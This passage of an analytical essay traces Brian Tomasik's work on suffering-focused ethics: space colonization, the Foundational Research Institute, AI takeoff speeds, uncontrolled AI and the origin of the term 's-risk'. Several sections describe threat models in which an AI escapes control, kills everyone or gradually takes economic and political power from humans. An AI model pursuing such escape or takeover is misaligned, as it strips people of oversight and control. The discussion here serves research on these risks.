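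The result also depends heavily on the assumption that humans would be half as bad as aliens. If humans would be only a tenth as bad, the threshold in the first version falls from 0.75 to 0.55. But humans might also be worse than aliens because, as Tomasik points out, the minds they create are more likely to resemble human minds, and so more likely to suffer in ways that we would recognize. He calls these uncertainties a main reason he remains unsure whether colonization from Earth would be bad.

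### A calculation about nuclear winter

An essay on Felicifia, the utilitarian forum, considered what this means for people who work to prevent extinction. Much of its wording matches *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, so Tomasik very probably wrote it. The author again gives about 70 percent, and would press a button that stopped posthumans from colonizing the galaxy. But work to prevent extinction has effects besides making colonization more likely. People who reduce the risk of nuclear war, for instance, also prevent wars that civilization would survive. The survivors might be more frightened, tribal and aggressive, and a civilization descended from them might treat its digital minds more cruelly.

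The author tries to compare the two effects. If bad colonization has a value of −1 and good colonization +1, the expected value of colonization is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. He puts the chance that a nuclear winter ends technological progress for good at 0.004, and supposes that there are 40 survivable nuclear disasters for every permanent standstill, which gives them a probability of 0.16. He also assumes that a future without such a disaster would be 5 percent less barbaric, and that colonization has a probability of 0.2. The total effect of preventing nuclear winter is then

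(−0.4 × 0.004) + (0.16 × 0.05 × 0.2) = −0.0016 + 0.0016 = 0.

The author admits that he rigged the numbers to get zero, although he finds them fairly plausible.

However, the first term contains a mistake. Preventing a standstill leads to colonization only if colonization would otherwise happen, and the author gives that a probability of 0.2. The first term omits this factor, although the second includes it. With the correction, the first term is −0.4 × 0.004 × 0.2 = −0.00032, and the total is +0.00128. So on the author's assumptions, preventing nuclear winter reduces expected suffering. This would remain true as long as a future without nuclear disaster were more than 1 percent less barbaric.

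One could also question the author's choice, in the second term, to take 5 percent of the −1 for bad colonization rather than of the −0.4 for colonization in general. Changing this too leaves the total positive, at +0.00032. But all the inputs are guesses, and the guess about barbarism is especially hard to support. The author concedes that a disaster might make people take future suffering more seriously. He also says that if competition destroys human values anyway, it hardly matters how humane society was beforehand.

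On 19 March 2013 he added a note at the top of the essay saying that, after reading more, he was less convinced by its argument and more worried that people who reduce extinction risk might be causing astronomical amounts of net suffering in expectation. He did not explain which part of the argument he now doubted.

### Why Tomasik wanted a compromise

Tomasik came to reject the seemingly natural view that one should oppose colonization if it will probably cause vast suffering. Carl Shulman, who also writes about the long-term future, had urged him to consider cooperating with people who have other values, and after some resistance, Tomasik agreed.

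His first reason is that opposition would almost certainly fail. Someone will keep developing the technology, and whoever does will end up with most of the power. They will also tend to strongly want AI and space travel, since those who don't will have dropped out. Suffering reducers have a tiny chance of stopping them and a much better chance of persuading them to take precautions, such as not spreading wildlife and not running cruel simulations.

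An invented example shows why the second option could be worth more. A campaign with a one in a thousand chance of preventing colonization would reduce expected suffering by 0.1 percent. Now suppose that colonizers could halve the suffering by giving up just 1 percent of their resources. If friendly negotiation had a 1 percent chance of persuading them to do this, it would reduce expected suffering by 0.5 percent, five times as much. Tomasik adds that suffering reducers who compromise also benefit in the roughly 30 percent of cases in which he expects technology to prevent more suffering than it causes.

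Tomasik compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both do worse if both are selfish than if both cooperate. If one group raises money to promote colonization and another spends the same amount opposing it, their efforts may cancel out. Both would do better to give the money to a project they agree on. People with different values face such choices repeatedly. In political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments of the repeated game, the most successful strategies were "nice", meaning they never betrayed the other player first. Tomasik concludes that suffering reducers should not be the first to work against colonizers, though they may respond for a while if the colonizers ignore their concerns.

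The analogy is imperfect because each player in a prisoner's dilemma can hurt the other by refusing to cooperate, whereas a handful of essayists could do little to hurt the advocates of space travel. The advocates therefore had less reason to bargain than the players in Axelrod's tournaments. Tomasik's case relies more on most people already disliking suffering and perhaps accepting inexpensive precautions without being threatened. He also feared that hostility would make "suffering reducer" a term of abuse, just as Nazi crimes made eugenics more taboo.

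The essay on Felicifia mentions a drawback of friendship that *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* leaves out. If suffering reducers bring four people into effective altruism, perhaps three will prefer the more cheerful project of saving the world, and only one will work on suffering. The author calls this a real puzzle and does not solve it.

### Leaving the decision to our descendants

The argument from "option value" is that humanity should survive first and settle its ethical questions later. It applies to space colonization too, since our descendants could stay at home if colonization turned out to be a bad idea.

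Tomasik replies that this argument assumes our descendants will do the right thing. He expects them to make the wrong choice much of the time, because people usually want to create more life, not less. But he accepts that waiting might produce enough overall benefit to compensate those who want less suffering, if the others were willing to make concessions to them.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz, who think that preventing extinction is good, largely agree with him on this point. Future people would need good values, an accurate idea of what colonization would be like, and enough coordination to stop every group that wanted to go before they could turn down colonization for moral reasons. People like that would probably colonize space fairly humanely. The worst futures are mostly those controlled by malicious or indifferent agents, who would not stop for moral reasons.

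Suppose the future is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1. If people in the bad future recognized that it was bad and stayed at home, survival would be worth 0.5 on average. If the future were bad because the people in charge didn't care about suffering, they would colonize space anyway, and the average would be 0. Brauner and Grosse-Holz built a model in which the value of the future has a 90 percent chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9. The option to stay at home added only 0.07 to the average value.

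A later essay published by the Sentience Institute, a research group that studies how people extend moral concern to other beings, argues that once self-copying probes are travelling between the stars, nobody may be able to call them back. DiGiovanni makes a similar point about settlers too far apart to act together.

### Whether preventing extinction is good

Since option value adds little, the case for reducing extinction risk depends mainly on how good the average future would be. In their paper for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Althaus and Gloor compare reducing extinction risk to buying lottery tickets for possible futures. Buying more tickets makes a future of some kind more likely, but often does little to improve it.

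Brauner and Grosse-Holz first tried projecting today's world into space, with its mostly contented humans, miserable farm animals and huge numbers of small wild animals. The future came out positive when they weighted each being's welfare by its number of neurons, but negative when they used the square root of that number. The square root gives small animals far more weight, because an animal with a millionth as many neurons as a human counts for a thousandth as much instead of a millionth. They concluded that the projection could not settle whether the future would be positive or negative.

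Brauner and Grosse-Holz put more trust in an argument about what future people will want. Far more people wish others well than wish them harm, so powerful people in the future will probably create much more happiness than misery on purpose. Vast suffering could still arise as a side effect, for example among sentient machines that nobody cares about. But for the same resources, minds designed to be happy would contain much more happiness than machines designed for work would contain suffering. They therefore think that even a small amount of deliberate kindness could outweigh a good deal of indifference. This is plausible if future people do build minds designed to be happy in large numbers, which is the hardest part of the argument to check.

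Brauner and Grosse-Holz also argue that preventing extinction looks better once one considers its other effects. If humans died out, aliens or a new intelligent species on Earth might colonize space instead, perhaps less humanely. Most work against extinction also prevents smaller catastrophes, as the essay on Felicifia had argued five years earlier. They roughly estimate that the long-term benefit of preventing those catastrophes is half as large as the benefit of preventing extinction itself. They think targeted work against extinction is roughly neutral even for someone strongly focused on suffering. They expect work against extinction by AI to be positive even on this view, because an AI that killed everyone would probably colonize space itself.

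DiGiovanni replied in 2021 with moral and factual objections. The moral objection is to the assumption that enough happiness can make up for any amount of suffering. Combined with the total view of population ethics, this assumption leads to what philosophers call the Very Repugnant Conclusion. According to this conclusion, a world where everyone is extremely happy and nobody suffers is worse than a world with an even larger number of people in torment, if the second world also has enough people whose lives are barely worth living. DiGiovanni fears that the real future might resemble a milder version of the second world, with astronomical numbers of miserable beings among a much larger number who are doing fairly well.

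He acknowledges that theories prioritizing suffering can have strange consequences of their own, such as that enough pinpricks might outweigh any amount of bliss. He concludes that people should be very uncertain about these theories, and therefore less confident that preventing extinction is good.

DiGiovanni doubts that moral progress will protect the powerless. Someone in 1921 might have predicted that moral progress would keep human-caused suffering from increasing, and factory farming would have proved them badly wrong. He expects digital minds to seem even stranger to people than animals do. He also thinks our descendants are unlikely to relieve more suffering in the universe than they cause. But he firmly opposes trying to make extinction more likely, because that would discredit the effort to reduce suffering, betray people with other values and perhaps cause catastrophes that fall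 short of extinction. He wants people on both sides to work on improving the future instead, which is close to what Tomasik had recommended.

The two sides agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that colonization looks bad on strongly suffering-focused views, and DiGiovanni accepts that preventing extinction is probably good on views that weigh happiness and suffering about equally. Much of their disagreement is about how seriously to take strongly suffering-focused views.

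Attitudes to risk can also change the answer. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction* defends decision theories that give more weight to worse outcomes, and notes that these theories sometimes favour hastening extinction. If the future has a 60 percent chance of being worth +1 and a 40 percent chance of being worth −1, its expected value is +0.2. Someone cautious enough to treat the bad outcome as 60 percent likely would value the same future at −0.2.

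### Torres and the prospect of war in space

In 2018 the philosopher Phil Torres published an argument against colonization in the journal *Futures*, this time based mainly on war. Torres expected people spreading through space to evolve into many species with different bodies, religions and politics. These species would live in permanent fear of one another, much as the philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought people would live without a government, and would often fight with enormously powerful weapons. Bostrom had counted every century of delay as an immense loss, although he thought safety mattered more. The blog post *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) quotes Torres's opposite conclusion, that every second of delay is immensely desirable, "and the longer the delay, the better". In a popular article, *Why we should think twice about colonizing space* (2018), Torres added that colonization, which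 many people support as insurance against extinction, might make extinction more likely.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković answered Torres in the same journal with *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (Cirkovic, 2018). He agrees that discussions of our future in space should take s-risks into account, but finds Torres's picture of that future unpersuasive. He argues that aggression and tribal loyalty are products of natural selection, and that minds that can copy themselves and live in computers would no longer be subject to it. But such minds might still compete for energy or disagree about religion, as Ćirković partly admits when he says that Torres has to show that these motives would be strong enough to cause wars.

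Cirkovic is more convincing about the practical difficulties. Torres had mentioned weapons that could destroy whole galaxies. Cirkovic calculates that tearing the Milky Way's stars apart would take about 6 × 10^50 joules, equivalent to converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns into energy. Even then, the destruction would take tens or hundreds of millions of years, which would give the enemy time to prepare. An ordinary invasion of another star system would be slow and take a lot of resources, and the defenders would have a large advantage. Anyone who only wanted resources could go to one of the billions of undefended stars instead.

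Cirkovic also objects that Torres treats all colonization alike. A message to a colony in our solar system takes minutes or hours, so a settlement on Mars need not become more foreign to Earth than a distant province once was to its capital. Only colonies thousands of light years away would be as isolated as Torres describes. And if diversity leads to war, it should worry us on Earth too, where technology will probably make people more different and enemies are much easier to reach. Torres's reasoning would then justify a government that forces everyone to stay alike, which Cirkovic finds repugnant.

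Most of this reply does not affect Tomasik's argument, because a peaceful civilization could still run cruel simulations and suffering subroutines. Cirkovic says good simulations would make up for the bad ones "even on the most suffering-averse moral theories", but this is false of negative utilitarianism.

Cirkovic's point about aliens does bear on Tomasik's argument. If intelligent life is reasonably common, as Cirkovic thinks recent astrobiology suggests, another species could colonize the galaxy if humans don't, and it might cause more suffering than we would. The possibility that intelligent life is common is a reason to raise P, the probability in Tomasik's calculation that aliens would come. Cirkovic gives no figure for P, so we can't tell whether he would put it above 0.75.

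## The Foundational Research Institute and Tomasik's essays of 2014 and 2015

On 11 July 2013, Tomasik started a Facebook poll to name a new organization that would study future suffering. According to Timelines, the Foundational Research Institute (FRI) began work that month, with Tomasik as one of its founders. In October he left Microsoft to concentrate on research.

FRI was a small group with broad interests. A research plan from 2016 still included wild animals, and one of its blogs was called *Crucial Considerations*, a term for facts or arguments that would overturn a person's priorities. Kaj Sotala was at FRI by July 2015, when the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with dangerous technologies, named him in its first round of grants for AI safety. David Althaus and Caspar Oesterheld discussed AI with Tomasik and influenced his writing on it. Tomasik described MIRI, the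 larger and older AI safety group, as having more conventional values. He knew of no organization besides FRI that approached AI safety mainly as a way to avoid futures full of suffering.

### Research instead of a measurable charity

Tomasik wrote *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World* on 28 October 2013, the same month he left Microsoft. In it he argues that it is very hard to tell how much good an action does, or even whether it does good or harm by one's own values (Tomasik, 2013). This argument helps explain why he might prefer research to funding charities with measurable results.

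One response is to choose something measurable, such as the number of animals spared per dollar, and assume that the larger indirect effects will turn out well. Tomasik prefers actions that seem likely to help in many scenarios. Many of these are what he calls "meta-level" activities, such as philosophical inquiry, building institutions that benefit everyone, and effective altruism in general. Buhler (2025) explains in *A summary of Tomasik's Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World* that he prefers them because unknown effects matter even when nobody can measure them, and we have no grounds to assume that the good and bad ones cancel out.

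Taking indirect effects seriously can also shrink the huge differences that people report between charities. Suppose that one charity does 1,000 units of direct good per dollar and another does 1 unit. If each also does 5,000 units of indirect good, the first is only about 1.2 times as good as the second. If the first charity's indirect effects came to −2,000 units instead, it would do harm. (The figures are invented, but nobody has reliable ones.)

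Meta-level work has unpredictable effects too. Even persuading people to care about more kinds of beings, which seems helpful in almost any future, could do harm. DiGiovanni, citing Tomasik, warns in the Center on Long-Term Risk's guide that a civilization with such sympathies might create more of those beings because it valued their lives, and some of them might be miserable. So one still has to forecast the distant future to decide which actions are broadly beneficial. Research has the advantage that people can choose whether to act on its results, although they can also misuse what they learn.

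### What "Tomasik 2015" refers to

DiGiovanni writes in a 2023 guide that research on s-risks and attempts to reduce them "began only recently", and cites "Tomasik 2015a" as an example. This is the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), which Tomasik first wrote on 14 May 2014. The guide's reference list also dates four more of his essays to 2015: one on charity, one on space colonization, *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* and *Reasons to Promote Suffering-Focused Ethics*.

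| Label in the guide | Subject | First written |
|---|---|---|
| 2015a | Artificial intelligence and suffering | 14 May 2014 |
| 2015b | Comparing charities under uncertainty | 28 October 2013 |
| 2015c | Cooperating with people who have other values | Not established |
| 2015d | Promoting suffering-focused ethics | Not established |
| 2015e | Space colonization | December 2011 |

Tomasik last revised the charity essay in 2015, and Buhler also calls it a 2015 post. The AI essay predates 2015, and Tomasik kept revising it until January 2019.

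The labels matter because Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014 and set off a wave of public discussion about AI. A reader who trusts the labels would think Tomasik's AI essay was a response to that discussion, though he had drafted much of it earlier. But the version now online also contains replies to Bostrom, updates from 2015 and discussions of work from 2016 and 2017, so some of its numbers may be from after 2014.

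### How Tomasik came to take AI seriously

Tomasik wrote the AI essay because he had found no detailed analysis of how people who care most about preventing suffering should approach advanced AI. He called this "a serious gap".

Tomasik was slow to see the subject as worth analysing. In 2005 a friend recommended a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and Tomasik assumed that Kurzweil was crazy. A year later he discovered Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now MIRI). Tomasik was embarrassed to mention the institute because the word "Singularity" made people think of cranks. When he studied machine learning at college, it looked to him like statistics with a more exciting name.

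Tomasik changed his mind after learning about cognitive science, because the processes in a brain, seen up close, looked as simple as the programs he had dismissed as "just a bunch of hacks". He reasoned that if evolution had made a mind by combining such parts, engineers might be able to do it too. He came to think there was about a 75 percent chance that humans would build AI of at least human level within roughly 300 years, barring a disruption such as nuclear war or a lasting economic collapse.

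### The case for a gradual takeoff

In a "hard takeoff", a single AI project becomes superintelligent very quickly and leaves everyone else behind. In a "soft takeoff", AI transforms society gradually and many groups have similar systems at any one time. Tomasik had long leaned towards Yudkowsky's view that the takeoff would be hard. In early 2014 a friend argued that a lack of computing power would slow the takeoff, and after more reading Tomasik decided that a soft takeoff was more likely.

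The usual argument for a hard takeoff is that progress will speed up once AIs can improve themselves. Let I be the intelligence of the best AIs. While humans do the work, I grows by a fixed amount c each year:

dI/dt = c, so I grows in a straight line.

Once AIs do the work, their progress depends on how intelligent they already are:

dI/dt = kI, so I grows exponentially.

Tomasik replies that the constants matter. For example, suppose intelligence (I) starts at 100 and humans can add 10 points a year, while AIs working alone would add 2 percent a year. The exponential curve would take about 133 years to catch up with the straight line. He also sees no strong reason why progress should be proportional to intelligence, since the problems may get harder as the systems get better. And humans currently improve machines far less intelligent than themselves, which is usually easier than improving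 something equally intelligent.

He also borrows an argument from J. Storrs Hall, a writer on AI. An AI trying to take over the world by improving itself would have to outpace an economy of seven billion people with all their factories and natural resources. It would probably do better to specialize and trade, as ambitious people do.

Bostrom had suggested that an AI might suddenly become able to understand what it reads and then absorb the whole internet. Tomasik asks why an AI that could read like a six-year-old would not have absorbed the internet before anyone built one that could read like a ten-year-old. Companies rarely wait for perfection when a modest improvement would give them an advantage over competitors.

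The best argument against Tomasik, as he recognizes, is that digital minds could be fast and easy to copy. An AI that thinks 10,000 times as fast as a person might do the work of 10,000 engineers. He answers that many groups would have nearly equal systems by then, so the leader would not necessarily get far ahead. That depends on how closely its rivals follow. If digital researchers work 10,000 times as fast as humans, a one-month lead could equal more than 800 years of human research. Tomasik's argument is therefore stronger for the years before AI matches human researchers than for the years after.

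If the takeoff is hard, suffering reducers should try to influence the few people who build the decisive system. In a soft takeoff, governments, companies and public opinion matter more. Tomasik thinks humans could still lose control in a soft takeoff, because machines could become useful trading partners, then outcompete people in business, and end up with most of the wealth and political power without a sudden revolt.

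### Forecasts that events have overtaken

Tomasik wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI in less than 50 years, and that his median estimate might be about 90 years, which from 2014 would mean 2104. DiGiovanni's guide cites a 2022 survey, taken before ChatGPT appeared, in which machine-learning researchers gave a median date of 2059 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

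None of these dates has passed, so it is too early to call the forecasts of human-level AI wrong. But AI has already outpaced several of Tomasik's expectations about the steps toward it. In one of his hypothetical scenarios, digital assistants could do most of a human assistant's work by 2065. Today's chatbots already do much of that work, at least where it consists of reading and writing. In November 2015 he added that powerful software tools would arrive long before competent autonomous agents, because common sense is hard to program. Companies now sell AI agents that write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision.

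AI safety also drew attention sooner than Tomasik expected. He guessed that it would become a mainstream political topic within 25 to 50 years, but governments held an international summit on it in 2023. In February 2015 he had already written that the publicity after Bostrom's book came far sooner than he had imagined.

His case for a soft takeoff has held up better. AI has improved through many releases by competing companies, and these have changed how people work before any machine could do everything a person can. Later progress may still be less gradual.

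### Would an uncontrolled AI cause more suffering?

Tomasik argues, contrary to the popular picture, that a rogue AI that killed everyone might not end suffering, because even an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips might create minds that suffer. He takes the same position in his essay on space colonization. He prefers the terms "controlled" and "uncontrolled" AI to "friendly" or "aligned" AI, partly because the humans who control an AI may be evil.

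He compares the two outcomes with what he calls "made-up" estimates in arbitrary units, with suffering as a negative number. "Human-inspired" is his term for an AI that pursues human values:

| Source of suffering | Uncontrolled AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering subroutines | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Projects that humans would find crazy or extreme | −10 | |
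| Unforeseen ways to create more universe or more computation | −100 | −70 |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake | | −100 |
| Sadists with access to computing power | | −15 |
| Preserving wild nature on Earth and elsewhere | | −0.2 |
| Environmentalists' simulations of nature | | −3 |
| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | | +50 |

Humans have more empathy than most AIs would, so they might treat experimental subjects more gently. But human values are complicated. A paperclip needs no further attention once it exists, whereas a simulated paradise has to keep running, which may take many more sentient subroutines. People also want to simulate other people. Most of those simulations might be pleasant, but some could contain violent games with conscious victims, or insects that suffer in the background because nobody thought about them.

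Tomasik doesn't total his figures, but they sum to −210 for the uncontrolled AI and −228.2 for the human-inspired one, which slightly favours the uncontrolled AI. Later in the same essay, however, he says that a first-guess calculation may favour the human-inspired one. Perhaps he changed some of the figures and left the later passage as it was. The difference is too small to mean much, since changing the entry for valued simulations from −100 to −80 would reverse the ranking.

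Some uncontrolled AIs might aim to minimize something rather than maximize it. An AI designed to eliminate cancer, for example, would favor a smaller universe, with less room for cancer. For such "minimizers", Tomasik changes the −100 for creating more universe to +50, which brings the total to −60. If one uncontrolled AI in five were a minimizer, the average would be −180. He guesses that minimizers are less common than maximizers but doesn't know by how much.

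An uncontrolled AI might also contain fewer feeling minds than the table suggests. Once its factories were running smoothly, they might need only a few intelligent supervisors. Tomasik quotes the philosopher Susan Schneider, who points out that humans mostly use conscious attention for unfamiliar tasks, and little would be unfamiliar to a superintelligence. Simulating a planet atom by atom would also seem to take a computer at least as large as the planet, so an AI would have to leave out most of the detail. But it could still use its computing power to simulate the animals and people, the parts that might suffer.

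Tomasik's most influential worry in this discussion is about AIs whose goals are almost right. Suppose that designers want an AI to create vast numbers of happy simulated people, and the AI saves computing power by simulating them imperfectly. The simulated people might develop mental disorders. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would have no reason to create such people, and designers with full control of their AI would notice and fix the mistake. The danger may therefore be greatest when safety research has advanced far enough to give an AI roughly human goals, but not far enough to keep it under control. Later writers call this kind of failure a "near miss".

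Progress in AI safety could therefore make the worst outcomes more likely before it makes them less likely. Tomasik still thought that controlled AI was more likely good than bad on balance, but he admitted that his analysis had "huge error bars" and that considerations he had missed might outweigh everything in it.

### Brain emulation

Engineers might also create digital minds by copying human brains into computers, neuron by neuron. Tomasik found it easier to say what suffering reducers should want in the case of these brain emulations, because they would be much more like us than other AIs. Their goals would include both getting more of some things and avoiding others. They would probably want to colonize space, and they might keep some human sympathy. Nobody could hope that an uncontrolled society of emulations would stay on Earth or consist of minimizers, two possibilities that make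 other uncontrolled AIs hard to judge.

A careless race to build emulations would probably lead to more suffering than a slower process in which altruists had some influence, even if those altruists cared about more than suffering. So suffering reducers can work with almost everyone else to make the transition safer and more humane.

Tomasik disagreed with Bostrom about how emulations would affect later AI. Bostrom thought that building them first would mean two dangerous transitions, from humans to emulations and then from emulations to other AIs. Tomasik replied that emulations would think as fast as the AIs they built, so an early AI would have less of an advantage over them than it would over us. He still gave work on safer emulation a low priority because he thought engineers were slightly more likely to build human-level AI from scratch first.

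### What Tomasik advised suffering reducers to do

Tomasik scored several kinds of AI work out of ten for their value to suffering reducers. He called the scores rough and subjective:

| Kind of work | Score |
|---|---|
| Finding out whether controlled or uncontrolled AI causes more suffering | 10 |
| Designing AI safety measures that focus on suffering | 10 |
| Solving the general problem of controlling AI and giving it the right values | 4 |
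| Studying the economics and politics of an AI takeoff | 3 |
| Encouraging people to cooperate on the values they give AI | 2 |
| Making brain emulation safer | 2 |
| Influencing the morals of the people likely to control AI | 2 |
| Promoting a single world power over many competing ones | 1 |

Tomasik gave the first question the highest rating because the answer could reverse the value of other projects. If controlled AI turned out to cause more suffering than uncontrolled AI, ordinary safety work would be harmful by his values. None of the well-known figures in AI safety had examined the question, because reducing suffering was not their main priority.

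Tomasik's suffering-focused safety measures were ways to make an AI "fail safe", so that it would not spread suffering through space even if it escaped control. Designers might choose minimizing goals, or simple goals that need fewer sentient subroutines. Choosing between goals is difficult, though. An AI that aimed to make one paperclip on each planet would need few resources to do so, which would leave it plenty for checking its work by running simulations and experiments. But unlike an AI that aimed to make as many paperclips as possible, it would have no reason to create new universes, and it would be easier to bargain with.

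The obvious precaution would be to stop an uncontrolled AI from colonizing space, but Tomasik notes that anyone who could do that could probably have controlled the AI in the first place. Many people would also reject his proposals. They might say that if an AI is going to kill us, it should at least fill the universe with something interesting.

Tomasik recommended several steps, some of which could overlap. Suffering reducers would first spend five to ten years deciding whether they wanted human-controlled AI at all. If they did, they would spend another five to ten years getting to know researchers, then ten to twenty years campaigning for more safety funding. Done one after another, these steps would take from 2014 until between 2034 and 2054. This schedule is reasonable for someone who expects human-level AI around 2104, but risky if it could arrive in the 2030s.

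In keeping with his earlier case for compromise, Tomasik wanted friendly relations with AI developers and opposed lobbying for restrictions on their research, at least in the short term. He would have preferred slower AI development, but feared that loud warnings might start a military race and multiply funding for unsafe research by ten or even a hundred. He planned to work mainly on questions specific to suffering and to donate to AI safety when good opportunities came up. Several times as many talented altruists were already working on AI safety as on suffering in the far future, so he thought an extra person would probably find more neglected problems by working on far-future suffering.

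### Learning programs that might suffer

Tomasik had just been working on suffering subroutines, the smallest minds in his table. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (Tomasik, 2014), which he wrote in March and April of that year, discusses programs that learn from rewards and punishments. He concludes that the programs of the time had "a very small but nonzero degree of ethical importance".

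A reinforcement-learning program tries different actions and receives a number after each one, high for good results and low for bad. It also keeps an estimate of what each action will bring, and corrects the estimate when it turns out to be wrong. In a simple version of the method,

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward − old estimate).

Suppose a simulated robot expects a reward of 5 for turning left, but it hits a wall and receives −10. With a learning rate of 0.1, its new estimate is 5 + 0.1 × (−10 − 5) = 3.5, so it becomes a little less likely to turn left again. Neuroscientists have found that certain brain cells in animals respond similarly to the difference between expected and actual rewards. Tomasik thinks such parallels between programs and brains are striking enough to raise a moral question.

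His conclusion doesn't depend on a particular theory of consciousness. If consciousness comes in degrees, a simple learning program might have a tiny amount of it. If a thing is either conscious or not, we should still assign a small probability to the program being conscious. An essay on the same subject at Reducing Suffering ranks current programs below animals, including insects, because the programs' consciousness and emotions seem so limited.

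But there could be many of these programs. If one program mattered a billionth as much as a mouse, 10^18 programs would matter as much as a billion mice. In 2014, Tomasik noted that reinforcement learning was among the methods that businesses used least. It has since become a standard part of training chatbots. The case for looking into the question is therefore stronger than when he wrote.

A negative reward need not represent pain. If the designer adds 20 to every reward, the robot gets +10 for hitting the wall instead of −10. In a task that goes on forever, the program will still choose the same actions, because only the differences between rewards affect its choices. So nobody can tell from the minus sign alone whether the program is suffering or just doing less well than it could.

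The blog post *Do reinforcement learning systems feel pain or pleasure?* (2016) raises a different objection, that pleasure and pain do not depend strongly on what one expected and that a creature can feel them without learning anything. Someone who has had a toothache for a week fully expects it to hurt tomorrow, and it still hurts. But the robot's correction shrinks to nothing once the robot has learned to expect the wall, so if suffering consisted of that correction, a fully expected punishment would not hurt. The post acknowledges that Tomasik had made this point himself, but says he gave it too little weight.

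This is a good reason to doubt that the learning rule alone is what makes pain feel bad, but it does not rule out suffering in machines that share more with animals. In his AI essay, Tomasik considers robots that avoid danger, deal with unpredictable surroundings and have something like fear that makes them act quickly. A superintelligence might switch off a robot's fear before sending it into battle, but the robot could still be distressed at failing in its mission.

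Tomasik's paper inspired Daniel Filan, Buck Shlegeris, Jan Leike, Mayank Daswani and others to found People for the Ethical Treatment of Reinforcement Learners, according to the EA Forum's page of the same name. Tomasik had wanted scientists and the public to start talking about the subject. Daswani and Leike, both computer scientists, also published a proposed definition of happiness for reinforcement learners in 2015.

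### Johnson's objection to FRI's view of consciousness

Mike Johnson criticized the theory behind this work in an EA Forum post of 20 July 2017, "Why I think the Foundational Research Institute should rethink its approach". According to Timelines, Johnson argued against FRI's "type-A materialism". On this view, once science has explained everything a brain does, no fact about consciousness is left to explain.

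Tomasik holds a version of this view. He denies that experiences have an inner quality beyond the physical processes, and regards consciousness as a high-level concept that people apply to only some physical systems. On this view, if two people agree on every line of a program's code but disagree about whether it suffers, no experiment could show which of them is right. FRI, which wants to reduce suffering, could then spend years protecting learning programs without any way to find out whether it had helped anyone.

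Tomasik generally answers this kind of worry with a comparison to justice. People can argue sensibly about whether a law is just, even though the concept has no sharp boundaries and no instrument measures it. He thinks we can similarly decide which systems deserve concern by looking at what they do and how closely they resemble us, with help from neuroscience and computer science. In October 2016, he and Luke Muehlhauser of the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder, discussed which beings are conscious.

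The comparison shows that "suffering" can be a useful word without a sharp definition. But on Tomasik's view, someone who cares about mammals and not about learning programs would be making no factual mistake, so Tomasik could only appeal to that person's sympathy or sense of consistency. People who believe there is a fact about what a program feels avoid this problem, but they have no agreed test for finding that fact.

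The dispute matters most for suffering subroutines, which have little in common with humans. It matters much less for emulated human brains, because most people who think a computer could feel anything would expect an accurate copy of a person in agony to suffer.

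## How the term "s-risk" was defined and spread, 2016 and 2017

Tomasik wrote about astronomical amounts of suffering for years without a short name for the danger. His FRI colleagues David Althaus and Lukas Gloor introduced the term "s-risk" in *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering: A Neglected Priority*, published in September 2016. Max Daniel presented the idea at a conference in June 2017, and Kaj Sotala and Gloor wrote about it in the computing journal *Informatica* later that year.

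### The name and its changing definition

The earliest traceable use of "s-risk" is very probably in Althaus and Gloor's essay. In a June 2017 comment on the forum LessWrong, Althaus described it as the article that introduced the term. But according to a footnote in the copy on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website, Tomasik "essentially coined the term" in 2013. Both statements can be true if Tomasik came up with the phrase and Althaus and Gloor shortened it. Tomasik had called his essay on space colonization *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, and "s-risk" shortens that kind of phrase on the model of "x-risk", the usual abbreviation for existential risk.

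Some doubt remains because the online copy is the August 2019 edition. However, Timelines used a copy from January 2018 and says that it "seems to already mention s-risks". Someone at FRI may also have used the term in conversation before September 2016.

Bostrom used the term "hyper-existential catastrophe", and Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 about "hyperexistential risk". The LessWrong wiki entry *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)* explains the latter as the risk of fates worse than death on an astronomical scale. According to the entry, all s-risks are arguably hyperexistential, but some hyperexistential risks may not be s-risks.

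The best-known definition of "s-risk", which refers to suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", may be newer than the term. The Center on Long-Term Risk's later guide attributes that wording to "Althaus and Gloor 2016", but when Baumann quoted the essay in 2017, the definition compared the suffering with all suffering on Earth so far. Daniel's talk and Sotala and Gloor's article use nearly the same words as Baumann's quotation. Althaus and Gloor therefore very probably first compared s-risks with past suffering on Earth and switched to expected future suffering later, in the August 2019 edit or an earlier one.

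Their example of 10^25 unhappy individuals among 10^35 happy ones fits the newer definition awkwardly but is fairly clearly an s-risk under the older one, so it may be left over from 2016.

### Althaus and Gloor's argument

Althaus and Gloor begin by pointing out that humanity could survive and still have a terrible future. They think a tiny portion of possible futures would count as a "utopia" on almost any moral view. Other good futures would contain vast happiness and perhaps some serious suffering, and the bad ones would contain more suffering than anyone has ever seen.

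Althaus and Gloor find it plausible that the future contains quite a bit more happiness than suffering in expectation, if extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally. But they say most of the expected happiness comes from a few unlikely scenarios, so the median future is less likely to be good. Suppose that one future in a hundred is worth +1,000 and each of the others is worth −1. The average is about +9, although 99 of the hundred futures are bad.

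Althaus and Gloor next argue that people underestimate how much suffering to expect. They mention optimism bias, the tendency to overrate the chances of good events and underrate those of bad ones. They also think that regularly contemplating vast suffering is demotivating and can lead to depression, whereas working towards a utopia is inspiring. Someone who works against extinction is also protecting their own life and family, while the victims of an s-risk may be small, strange minds in the distant future.

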